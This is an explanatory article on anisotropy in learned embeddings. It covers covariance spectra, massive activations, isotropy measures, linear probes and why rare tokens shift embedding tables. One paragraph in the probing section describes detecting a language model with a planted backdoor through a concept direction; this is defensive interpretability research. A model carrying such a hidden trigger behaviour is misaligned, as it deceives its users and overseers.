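# Anisotropy in learned embeddings and its effects on interpretation and probing

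## Embeddings, variance and linear probes

An embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a neural network uses to represent an input. Language models assign one to every token (a word or a piece of a word), and other networks produce one for a whole sentence or an image. The intermediate vectors inside a network, called hidden activations, are also embeddings in this broad sense. Each token's vector has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B.

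A set of embeddings is anisotropic when it varies much more in some directions than in others, which is common in trained networks. Anisotropy matters for extracting information from embeddings because the usual tools, from similarity scores to linear classifiers, depend on how much the embeddings vary in each direction. Most problems arise because a direction can have high variance and still be useless for the question being studied.

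### Concepts as directions

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers mostly study the residual stream: a running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the stream after layer L as a sum:

h(L) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(L) + MLP(L)

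h(0) is the token's input embedding. Attn(k) is the output of layer k's attention module, which moves information between token positions. MLP(k) is the output of the same layer's multi-layer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters a module.

This additive form is one reason to look for concepts as directions. Suppose a module adds the same vector v whenever a text is in French. Later modules can detect French by projecting the stream onto v, which measures how far it extends along v, as long as little else varies along that direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this example. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, that the projection onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding or subtracting the direction changes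 the model's behaviour to match.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. The evidence favours the weak version. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, emotion, space and time, and the truth of factual statements, according to the literature review in *Representations in Motion* (2026), though such directions do not always carry over from one phrasing to another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point to days and months as exceptions, which models can represent as circles that require two dimensions rather than a single direction.

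### Mean, covariance and isotropy

The mean μ of a set of embeddings with d entries each is the centre of the set. Their covariance matrix Σ is a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is the average of (xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ) over all embeddings x. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries show whether two coordinates rise and fall together. The variance along the direction of any vector v of length 1 is vᵀΣv.

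A vector v is an eigenvector of Σ if Σv = λv, meaning that multiplying by Σ only scales v. The number λ is its eigenvalue. If v has length 1, then vᵀΣv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along v. Every d × d covariance matrix has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, called the principal components (PCs). PC1 is the one with the largest variance. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The PC1 share is the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all, which gives the fraction of the total variance that lies along PC1.

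A cloud is isotropic when Σ is proportional to the identity matrix, so that all eigenvalues are equal and every direction has the same variance. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a line, a disk and a ball in three-dimensional space. Up to scale, their eigenvalues are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so only the ball is isotropic. Moving the whole cloud does not affect whether it is isotropic, because Σ is computed after subtracting the mean.

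### Three conditions under one name

Much of the literature defines anisotropy in terms of cosine similarity instead. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, defined isotropic as "directionally uniform" and measured it by the average cosine between randomly chosen words. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, still describe anisotropic embeddings as vectors in a narrow cone with high pairwise cosine. *CASE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, examines the cosine between each embedding and the mean vector.

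High values of these cosines usually indicate a common offset, a mean vector far from zero that all the embeddings share. An uneven spectrum, in which a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, is a separate condition. Outlier coordinates, single vector entries whose values or variance far exceed the others, are a third condition that is also called anisotropy or discussed as if it were the same thing. Three two-dimensional point clouds are enough to distinguish these conditions. Their values are normally distributed except where the table mentions jumps.

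| Condition | How the two coordinates behave | Mean | Spectrum | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common offset only | Each has variance 1; no correlation | (10, 10) | 1, 1 | 0.995 |
| Uneven spectrum only | Each has variance 50.5; covariance 49.5 | (0, 0) | 100, 1 | 0 |
| Outlier coordinate only | Each has variance 1; no correlation; the first owes half its variance to jumps to +100 or −100, once in 20,000 embeddings | (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 0 |

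The first cloud is perfectly isotropic by the covariance definition, yet its average cosine is almost 1. The second cloud has a PC1 share of 99% and an average cosine of zero. Neither of its coordinates stands out, because its long axis runs diagonally between them.

Real embeddings show the same dissociations. Rudman and colleagues found a very large offset in GPT-2 embeddings, whose mean vector has entries ranging from −32.36 to 198.19. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025), the input token embeddings of almost all the models had mostly positive pairwise cosines. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, split GPT-2 embeddings into clusters and centred each one on zero. Random pairs then had cosines near zero, but the embeddings were still far from evenly spread. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable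 Anisotropic Regularization*, argue that subtracting the mean does not change isotropy, so when papers claim to restore isotropy this way, any gains they report on similarity tasks probably come from something else.

The third row of the table is somewhat contrived, because an outlier coordinate normally occurs with one of the other conditions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) describe the two simple cases in *All Bark and No Bite*. A coordinate with a large but nearly constant value pushes every cosine towards 1, while the differences between cosines still come from the rest of the vector. A coordinate with mean zero and enormous variance doesn't change the average cosine but controls the differences. The outliers they found in trained language models tend to have both a mean far from zero and high variance. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average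 −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Jumps as rare as those in the table also occur in real models as massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions.

Outlier coordinates, unlike the other two conditions, depend partly on the axes in which the vectors are stored. Rotating a cloud doesn't change its spectrum, and therefore its PC1 share, or the length of its mean vector, but it can spread one huge entry over all the coordinates. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a machine translation chip whose designers rotate the residual stream to spread outlier values over every channel. They adjust the weights that read and write the stream so that, in exact arithmetic, the model computes the same thing as before.

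A reader who sees the word "anisotropy" in a paper has to find out what its authors measured. Some recent work makes this easy. For example, *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports average cosine and a covariance-based score as separate quantities.

### Linear probes and concept directions

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a network's embeddings while the network stays frozen. It computes a score wᵀx + b from an embedding x, with weights w and a constant b learned in training. For a yes-or-no property, the sign of the score gives the answer.

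A concept direction is a direction in embedding space proposed as the representation of a concept. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means, which averages the embeddings of each class and subtracts one average from the other. This can work well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model with a planted backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The researchers computed a difference of means from prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. A prompt with the trigger had a higher projection onto that direction than one without it more than 99% of the time, even though the prompts used to compute the direction did not need to contain the trigger.

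Yao and colleagues object to the common practice of treating probe weights and a difference of means, both lists of d numbers, as interchangeable. They argue that the weights are a readout and the difference is a displacement, and that the two respond differently to a change of scale. If one coordinate doubles in size, the displacement's entry for that coordinate also doubles, while the probe's weight has to halve to give the same score. Yao and colleagues also note that ranking directions by variance, as in principal component analysis, requires deciding how large one axis is relative to another, whereas taking a difference of means does not.

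An accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from the embeddings, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later computation, or the probe may rely on something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing the activation along the probe's direction and observing the model's output.

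Probes can read information accurately from activations that do not affect a model's output, and only weakly from activations that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines an image model that counts objects. In its final layer, probes read the count accurately from the image patches that contain the objects, but those patches no longer affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches do affect the answer, although probes recover the count from them only weakly. The features that a single probe weights heavily can also differ in how much they affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B and broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Of the 100 features that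 best matched the probe's weights, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed the answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed it on 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

### A toy data set

A data set simple enough to work through by hand shows that an axis's variance does not determine how useful it is to a linear probe. The data set has three independent axes and two classes of equal size, and values within each class are normally distributed.

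| Axis | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 30 | 10 | 100 | 98.8% |
| Concept | +1 in one class, −1 in the other | 0.5 within each class | 1.25 | 1.2% |
| Near-silent | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001% |

The variance along the concept axis is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, where 0.25 comes from the scatter within each class and 1 from the gap between the classes. The other two axes are unrelated to the concept. Since the axes are independent, Σ is diagonal and the axes are the principal components, with the loud axis as PC1.

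All three conditions are present here. The mean vector (30, 0, 0) is a common offset, the spectrum (100, 1.25, 0.0001) is very uneven, and the loud axis is an outlier coordinate. Rotating the cloud until the loud axis points equally along all three coordinates removes the outlier, because each coordinate then has a mean of about 17.3 and a variance between 33 and 35. The offset still has length 30, and the spectrum does not change.

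A probe that uses only the sign of the concept axis makes a mistake when an embedding falls more than two standard deviations to the wrong side of its class mean. This happens 2.3% of the time, so the probe's accuracy is 97.7%. A researcher who keeps only PC1 retains 98.8% of the variance but can classify no better than chance. Any method that weights directions by their variance has this problem to some degree, because it gives PC1 more weight than the concept axis.

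Low-variance directions pose the opposite hazard. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. The probe with the lowest error was trained without a penalty on the size of its weights, and it relied heavily on directions with very little variance. They then took the activation for one person and replaced its component along that probe's direction with the component from another person's activation. The model's answers came no closer to the second person's birth decade than they did without the intervention.

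In the toy data, variance is only a matter of units. Dividing the high-variance axis by 100 raises the concept axis's share of the variance to 99.2% and leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged. In a trained network, scale matters because later layers use the vector at its actual scale. A high-variance direction that is useless for detecting one concept may still be necessary for the model's computation.

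## Measuring how few directions hold the variance

To measure anisotropy, a researcher chooses a layer and token positions, decides whether to include the first token of each text and whether to subtract the mean, then computes the spectrum and summarises it. The choices made before computing the spectrum can matter more than the formula used to summarise it. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text lowers the PC1 share from 97% to 3%. The summary should contain more than one number, because no single measure covers both a common offset and an uneven spectrum.

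### Choosing the layer and the tokens

The spectrum can change completely between one layer and the next, so a measurement describes only the layer it was taken from. The result also depends on whether the vectors are taken before or after a normalisation step, and on what counts as one embedding. Running text through a model yields one vector per token occurrence, so common words contribute many vectors. The token-embedding table has one row per vocabulary entry, so a rare entry counts as much as "the".

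Whether the first token is included matters because massive activations often occur there. Suppose one token in 100 has the value 1,000 along some direction and the other 99 have the value 0. The mean along that direction is 10, and the variance is 0.01 × 1,000² − 10² = 9,900. If the other directions have a total variance of 300, the PC1 share is 97%. Excluding these high-value tokens reduces the variance along that direction to 0.

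Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, recomputed the PC1 share of several language models after leaving out different tokens. They used residual stream activations at a middle layer, from Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at 128 tokens. Special tokens are markers the tokenizer adds, such as one for the beginning of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
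|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no beginning marker added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position works for GPT-2 and for Llama with its usual beginning marker, because the massive activations sit mainly at that position. It does almost nothing for Qwen-2.5-7B or Pythia-1.4B. Without the marker, Llama behaves like Pythia, and Gemma has no dominant direction to begin with. A researcher who skips the first token in one model because it worked in another may therefore leave the problem in place.

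Another option is to filter out tokens by vector length. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors, and PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all gave this result. At layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 lowered the share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of 20 removed no tokens, so the cutoff has to be checked at each layer.

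Text length also changes the PC1 share. If each text has a fixed number of massive activations, longer texts dilute them. In the example above, the PC1 share would be 77% if one token in 1,000 had a massive activation instead of one in 100. Delisle and Tan found a similar decline in the small model Pythia-160M. When they cut text into chunks of equal length, the PC1 share fell from 88% with 128-token chunks to 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049.

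The relevant figure depends on which tokens the later analysis will use, so it makes sense to measure anisotropy on those same tokens. The 97% for Llama is irrelevant to a probe trained on the last token of each text, because the probe never receives a vector from the first position. It is relevant to a sparse autoencoder trained on every position.

### Subtracting the mean

The covariance matrix Σ is computed after subtracting the mean μ, but some analyses skip this step and decompose the average of xxᵀ instead. That matrix equals Σ + μμᵀ, so a nonzero mean adds the squared length of μ to the apparent variance along μ. The cloud in the earlier table with mean (10, 10) and variance 1 in each coordinate has a PC1 share of 50%, the lowest possible in two dimensions. Without subtracting the mean, the eigenvalues are 201 and 1, and PC1 appears to hold 99.5% of the variance. A "variance explained"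 figure computed on uncentred vectors may therefore reflect the mean offset.

Anyone who wants to exclude the massive tokens should do so before computing the mean, because a few huge vectors can shift it. In the example with one massive token in 100, the mean is 10 along the massive direction, although the other 99 tokens have the value 0 there. Centring therefore gives those 99 tokens a shared offset of −10. If their other components are random, with a total variance of 300, the average cosine between two of them rises from 0 to 100/400 = 0.25.

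Delisle and Tan found something close to this alignment in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, where the absolute cosine between PC1 and the mean vector was 0.949. A token's position along PC1 also correlated with the length of its vector at more than 0.999. PC1 in that layer mostly separates very long vectors from the rest.

### Six measures

The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d of the covariance matrix equal the squared singular values of the centred data matrix divided by the number of tokens. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the shares p₁, …, p_d. Five of the six common measures use only these shares. The last column gives each measure's value for the toy data from the previous section, which has eigenvalues 100, 1.25 and 0.0001.

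| Measure | Formula | Toy data |
|---|---|---|
| Average random cosine | mean of x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) over random pairs x, y | 0.99 |
| PC1 share | p₁ | 98.8% |
| Components for 98% of variance | smallest k with p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.98 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) | 1.025 |
| Effective rank | exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − … − p_d ln p_d) | 1.07 |
| IsoScore | (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1) | 0.012 |

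Researchers normally compute the average random cosine without first subtracting the mean from the vectors. In the toy data it is 0.99 because the loud axis has a mean of 30. Centring the data reduces it to 0 and leaves the other five entries unchanged.

The participation ratio and the effective rank both estimate how many directions the cloud occupies. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both equal k. For the toy data, the participation ratio is 101.25² / (100² + 1.25²) = 10,251.6 / 10,001.6 = 1.025. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the total variance. For the toy data, the entropy is 0.0123 + 0.0543 + 0.00001 = 0.0665, so the effective rank is exp(0.0665) = 1.07. Small shares contribute almost nothing to the participation ratio because they are squared, whereas the logarithm in the entropy gives them more weight, so the effective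 rank is always at least as large as the participation ratio. Some papers apply the entropy formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and this would give the toy data an effective rank of 1.40.

Rudman and colleagues defined IsoScore as a procedure that rotates the cloud onto its principal components, scales the list of variances to length √d, measures the distance from that list to a list of ones, and maps the distance to a scale from 0 to 1. These steps simplify to the formula in the table, so IsoScore is the participation ratio rescaled to be 0 for a line and 1 for a cloud with equal variance in every direction. Reporting both adds no information, but IsoScore makes it easier to compare models of different widths.

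A few made-up spectra in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2, show where the measures part ways.

| Spectrum | PC1 share | Components for 98% | Participation ratio | Effective rank | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues equal | 0.13% | 753 | 768 | 768 | 1 |
| 97% on PC1, the rest spread evenly | 97% | 257 | 1.06 | 1.40 | 0.00008 |
| 98.5% on PC1, the rest spread evenly | 98.5% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 0.00004 |

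Moving 1.5% of the variance onto PC1 changes the component count from 257 to 1 but barely changes the participation ratio. The count depends heavily on the threshold whenever one direction dominates, while the participation ratio is then nearly insensitive to the other directions. The ratio always lies between 1/p₁ and 1/p₁², where p₁ is PC1's share of the variance, so a share of 97% fixes it between 1.03 and 1.06 however the remaining variance is spread across the other 767 directions. Describing those directions requires removing PC1 and measuring again.

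All the spectral measures need enough tokens. The covariance of N vectors has at most N − 1 eigenvalues above zero, so 500 tokens from a model with 4,096 dimensions cannot show more than 499 occupied directions. Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 activations. Rudman and Eickhoff computed isotropy on much smaller batches during training, so they used a variant called IsoScore*, which stabilises the covariance estimate by blending it with another.

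None of these numbers measures how good a model is. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger training batches consistently raise effective rank but do not guarantee better performance.

### The same cosine with opposite spectra

In real models, the average cosine and the spectrum can lead to opposite conclusions about anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measures both in 21 language models as part of a study of how models share representations across languages. The study used 10,000 tokens in each of ten languages. It computed the average cosine from 5,000 random pairs without centring, then centred the data and counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance. The figures below come from the layer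 of each model where the languages overlapped most by the study's measures.

| Model | Dimensions | Average cosine | Components for 98% | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 | 2,144 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 | 1,015 |
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same width and the same average cosine. A perfectly even spectrum in 4,096 dimensions would need 4,015 components to reach 98% of the variance, and OPT-6.7B comes fairly close to that. Its embeddings point the same way because of a common offset, and they vary in thousands of directions around it. Qwen3-8B has both an offset and a dominant direction. Average cosine doesn't distinguish the two models, but principal component analysis gives a nearly full-rank result for OPT-6.7B and a nearly one-dimensional result for Qwen3-8B.

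The true count for Qwen3-8B is probably 1 rather than the listed 2, because Holmström and colleagues set a minimum count of 2. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 alone holds 99.7% of the same model's variance at layer 7 and 99.1% at layer 18. Both shares exceed the 98% threshold, and the layer used here lies between those two. The count also depends on the threshold, and for BLOOM-560M it drops from 20 to 2 when the threshold is lowered from 98% to 90%.

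The other models in the study split the same way. Every Qwen3 model, SmolLM3-3B and every BLOOM model with at least 1.1 billion parameters has a component count of 2, at widths from 1,024 to 5,120. Every OPT and XGLM model has a count of at least 464. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting an average cosine and a component count together. Also reporting PC1's share of the variance would remove the ambiguity in the lowest counts.

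### Results across models

The earliest of these observations were of static word vectors, which assign each word one vector regardless of context. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) credits Mu and Viswanath (2018) with finding that such vectors share a large mean and a few dominant principal components, which encode word frequency more than meaning. Ethayarajh then measured average cosines in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, whose vectors depend on context, and found anisotropy throughout the layers. These cosines established a common direction but gave much less information about the spectrum.

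Delisle and Tan measured the spectrum more directly in recent models. The next table shows PC1's share of the variance at a middle layer, with all tokens included. The last column, derived from their comparison of sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis, gives the fraction of the variance outside PC1 that lies along the next 64 components.

| Model | Dimensions | PC1 share | Next 64 components, share of the rest |
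|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 96.9% | 46% |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 81.9% | 66% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 93.1% | 56% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 96.2% | 34% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 95.5% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 96.7% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 99.9% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 77.6% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 69.3% | 48% |

Size doesn't predict the PC1 share. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has about the same share as an eight-billion-parameter Llama, and the larger Gemma model has a lower share than the smaller one. The last column shows that the variance outside PC1 is spread across many directions. In Pythia-6.9B, the next 64 components capture only a quarter of the remaining variance. That is well above the 1.6% they would hold if the remaining variance were spread evenly, but most of it still lies along thousands of weaker directions. A participation ratio close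 to 1 would not show how this remaining variance is distributed.

Image models can have the same kind of spectrum. Delisle and Tan ran photographs through DINOv2-base, a vision transformer that represents each small square, or patch, of an image as a vector. PC1 held 96.2% of the variance among patches after layer 8, and the longest patch vector was 57 times the median length. A version of DINOv2 trained with registers has extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, and it can store intermediate results in these instead of in patches. In that version, PC1 held 4.0% of the variance and the longest vector was 1.7 times the median length.

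Token-embedding tables have received less attention. Shravan compared those of six models, from SmolLM2-135M to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base, and found GPT-OSS-120B's about 60 times as anisotropic as the next. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying values. If the measure was average cosine or PC1 share, neither of which can exceed 1, the second-highest value would be below 0.017, so the other five tables would all have little anisotropy. We also can't tell from the ratio alone whether GPT-OSS-120B's table has a large offset or a dominant component.

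The same caution applies to Mamba-130M, for which *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between vectors from different texts. Mamba replaces attention with a recurrent state, a running summary that the model updates at every token. The figure is not a PC1 share, so it does not mean that one direction holds 99.99% of the variance. A cosine of 0.9999 corresponds to an angle of 0.8 degrees, compared with 8 degrees for a cosine of 0.99. Wagh and Singh measured 0.984 in RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, when they averaged its token vectors over each sentence.

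Their figures for averaged Mamba outputs are inconsistent, at 0.9966 for 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark and 0.453 for ten sentences on unrelated topics. Benchmark pairs are often similar in meaning, which would raise the first figure, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The claim that Mamba's sentence vectors all point the same way is therefore better supported for the recurrent state than for the averaged outputs.

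### How the spectrum changes with depth

Delisle and Tan measured every layer of Pythia-160M and of three copies with random, untrained weights. They number the layers from 0. The table shows selected layers.

| Where the vectors come from | PC1 share, trained | PC2 share, trained | PC1 share, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 4.4–4.6% |
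| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11, the last | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% |

The dominant direction appears within the first four layers but is absent from the untrained copies, so in this model it comes from training and not from the architecture alone. The untrained copies are also a more realistic baseline than a perfectly even spectrum, in which each of the 768 directions would hold 0.13% of the variance. Their PC1 holds about 4%, probably because a few very common tokens recur constantly in the text. PC2 never exceeds 8%, so where the variance is concentrated in this model, it is almost always in one direction.

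Anisotropy often peaks in the middle layers of decoders, which are models that predict the next token from the preceding ones. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) found a bell-shaped curve of anisotropy across layers in every decoder it examined, including Pythia-2.8B, but not in encoders, which read a whole text at once. Average cosines also tend to be highest in the middle layers. In the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, Holmström and colleagues saw them rise quickly after the input, stay high through most of the network and drop sharply in the last two layers.

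Encoders can remain anisotropic in their final layers. When Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT with a penalty meant to make their embeddings more isotropic, the penalty mainly changed the early layers, and the later layers stayed highly anisotropic.

### Why Pythia can look isotropic

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, identified the large Pythia models as having isotropic embeddings, whereas Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held about 96% of the variance in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two pairs of researchers measured at different places in the network.

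Machina and Mercer analysed the final token's last-layer vectors, according to *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. Delisle and Tan's main figures come from middle layers. When they compared layers of Pythia-1.4B on the same data, PC1 held 93% of the variance at layer 12 but only 11% at layer 23, the last layer, even before the final normalisation. The choice of token explains much less of the difference, because leaving out the first position lowers Pythia-1.4B's middle-layer share only from 96% to 92%.

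The final normalisation lowers PC1's share further, from 64% to 6% in Pythia-160M. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. After the division, all vectors have the same length, so a group that makes up 3% of the tokens contributes 3% of the total squared length, however long its vectors were before. A direction that dominates only because of a few enormous vectors therefore loses its dominance unless the gains restore it. Machina and Mercer found that training adjusts the final normalisation of the large Pythia models in a way that favours isotropy, which suggests that the learned gains and constants also contribute to the drop.

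The measures also differ, because Machina and Mercer define isotropy as a uniform distribution around the origin, which rules out both a common offset and an uneven spectrum. A PC1 share computed after centring reflects only the spectrum, so a low share at the last layer is consistent with their conclusion but does not confirm all of it. The share after the final normalisation also comes from the small Pythia-160M, while their claim concerns the large models. The 11% in Pythia-1.4B suggests that larger models follow the same pattern, but a PC1 share taken after the final normalisation of a large Pythia model would test this more directly.

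Calling the normalised vectors of Pythia-160M "isotropic" is also an overstatement. They have no dominant direction, but their variance is far from equal across directions. PC1 holds 6.0% of the variance and PC2 holds 2.2%, so the participation ratio can be at most 194 out of 768, even if the remaining variance were spread evenly. In that case, IsoScore would be about 0.25.

Probes and sparse autoencoders usually take the residual stream before normalisation, so the raw PC1 share, above 90%, is the relevant figure for reading concepts from a middle layer of Pythia. Because the model's own modules receive a normalised copy of the stream, the raw share probably overstates how much of the variation in a module's input lies along PC1.

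## Where the dominant directions come from

Untrained copies of Pythia-160M have no dominant direction, so something in training creates it. Most of the proposed causes account for different conditions, although researchers often present them as rival explanations of "anisotropy". Rare tokens and the Adam optimiser together explain a common offset in the token embedding table. Massive activations explain the uneven spectrum and the outlier coordinates in hidden layers. Experiments that change the model or its training support both explanations. The evidence for self-attention or the geometry of language as a cause is mostly correlational.

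### Rare tokens and the output layer

A language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state h with the output embedding eᵢ of every token i in the vocabulary. The dot product eᵢ·h is token i's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(eᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ·h). Training minimises −log pₜ, where t is the true next token. The gradient of this loss is (pₜ − 1)h with respect to the true token's embedding and pᵢh with respect to every other embedding. Training moves against the gradient, so each step pulls the true token's embedding towards h and pushes all the others away.

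A rare token is almost never the true next token, so nearly all of its updates push its embedding away from the hidden states. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) analysed the extreme case of a token that never occurs in the training data. If some direction v has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling however far the token's embedding moves along v. Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them all, does not contain the origin.

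Layer normalisation almost guarantees that some vector has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Its output is hₖ = gₖzₖ + bₖ, where g and b are the learned gains and constants and the entries of z sum to zero. If no gain is zero, Σₖ hₖ/gₖ equals Σₖ bₖ/gₖ for every hidden state, so all hidden states lie on one plane. Unless Σₖ bₖ/gₖ is zero, this plane misses the origin, and either the vector with entries 1/gₖ or its negative has the same negative dot product with every hidden state. Llama models use a simpler normalisation that neither subtracts the mean nor adds a constant, so this argument does not apply to them.

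Real rare tokens do occur occasionally, and Gao and colleagues showed that, under certain smoothness and convexity conditions, the best embedding for such a token stays close to the one it would have if it never occurred. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their embeddings end up close together. Gao and colleagues trained a translation model with weight tying, which means that one table serves as both input and output embeddings. Almost all pairs of token embeddings in that model had a positive cosine.

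In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens. They trained a six-layer language model on Wikipedia text while freezing the embeddings of a group of rare tokens, 20% of the vocabulary, at their initial values. Freezing them raised the isotropy score of the whole embedding table from 0.293 to 0.739, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for frequent tokens rose from 0.426 to 0.840, although their embeddings trained as usual. Overall perplexity, a measure of prediction error, barely changed (20.77 and 20.78), but perplexity on the rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018. When Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare embeddings partway through training, the rare tokens' isotropy score dropped steeply and the frequent tokens' score followed.

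They also split the gradient of a rare embedding into parts and switched off each part separately. Removing the push from contexts where the true token was itself rare left the isotropy score at 0.317, close to the baseline. The push from contexts with a more common true token caused the low isotropy. Perplexity on rare tokens was also almost ten times as high with that push as without it.

### Why the result is a common offset

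Gao and colleagues described the embeddings as occupying a narrow cone. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, credit Biś and colleagues (2021) with showing that the embeddings have merely shifted together away from the origin. Once their mean is subtracted, the embeddings are nearly isotropic. The two descriptions are compatible because a round ball of points far from the origin fits inside a narrow cone with its tip at the origin.

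The update rule makes such a shift plausible. At each step, every embedding except the true token's moves in the same direction, away from h. If they all moved equally far, only their mean would change, not their covariance. In practice they move by different amounts, so the spectrum can change too, but the shared part of the movement only shifts the mean.

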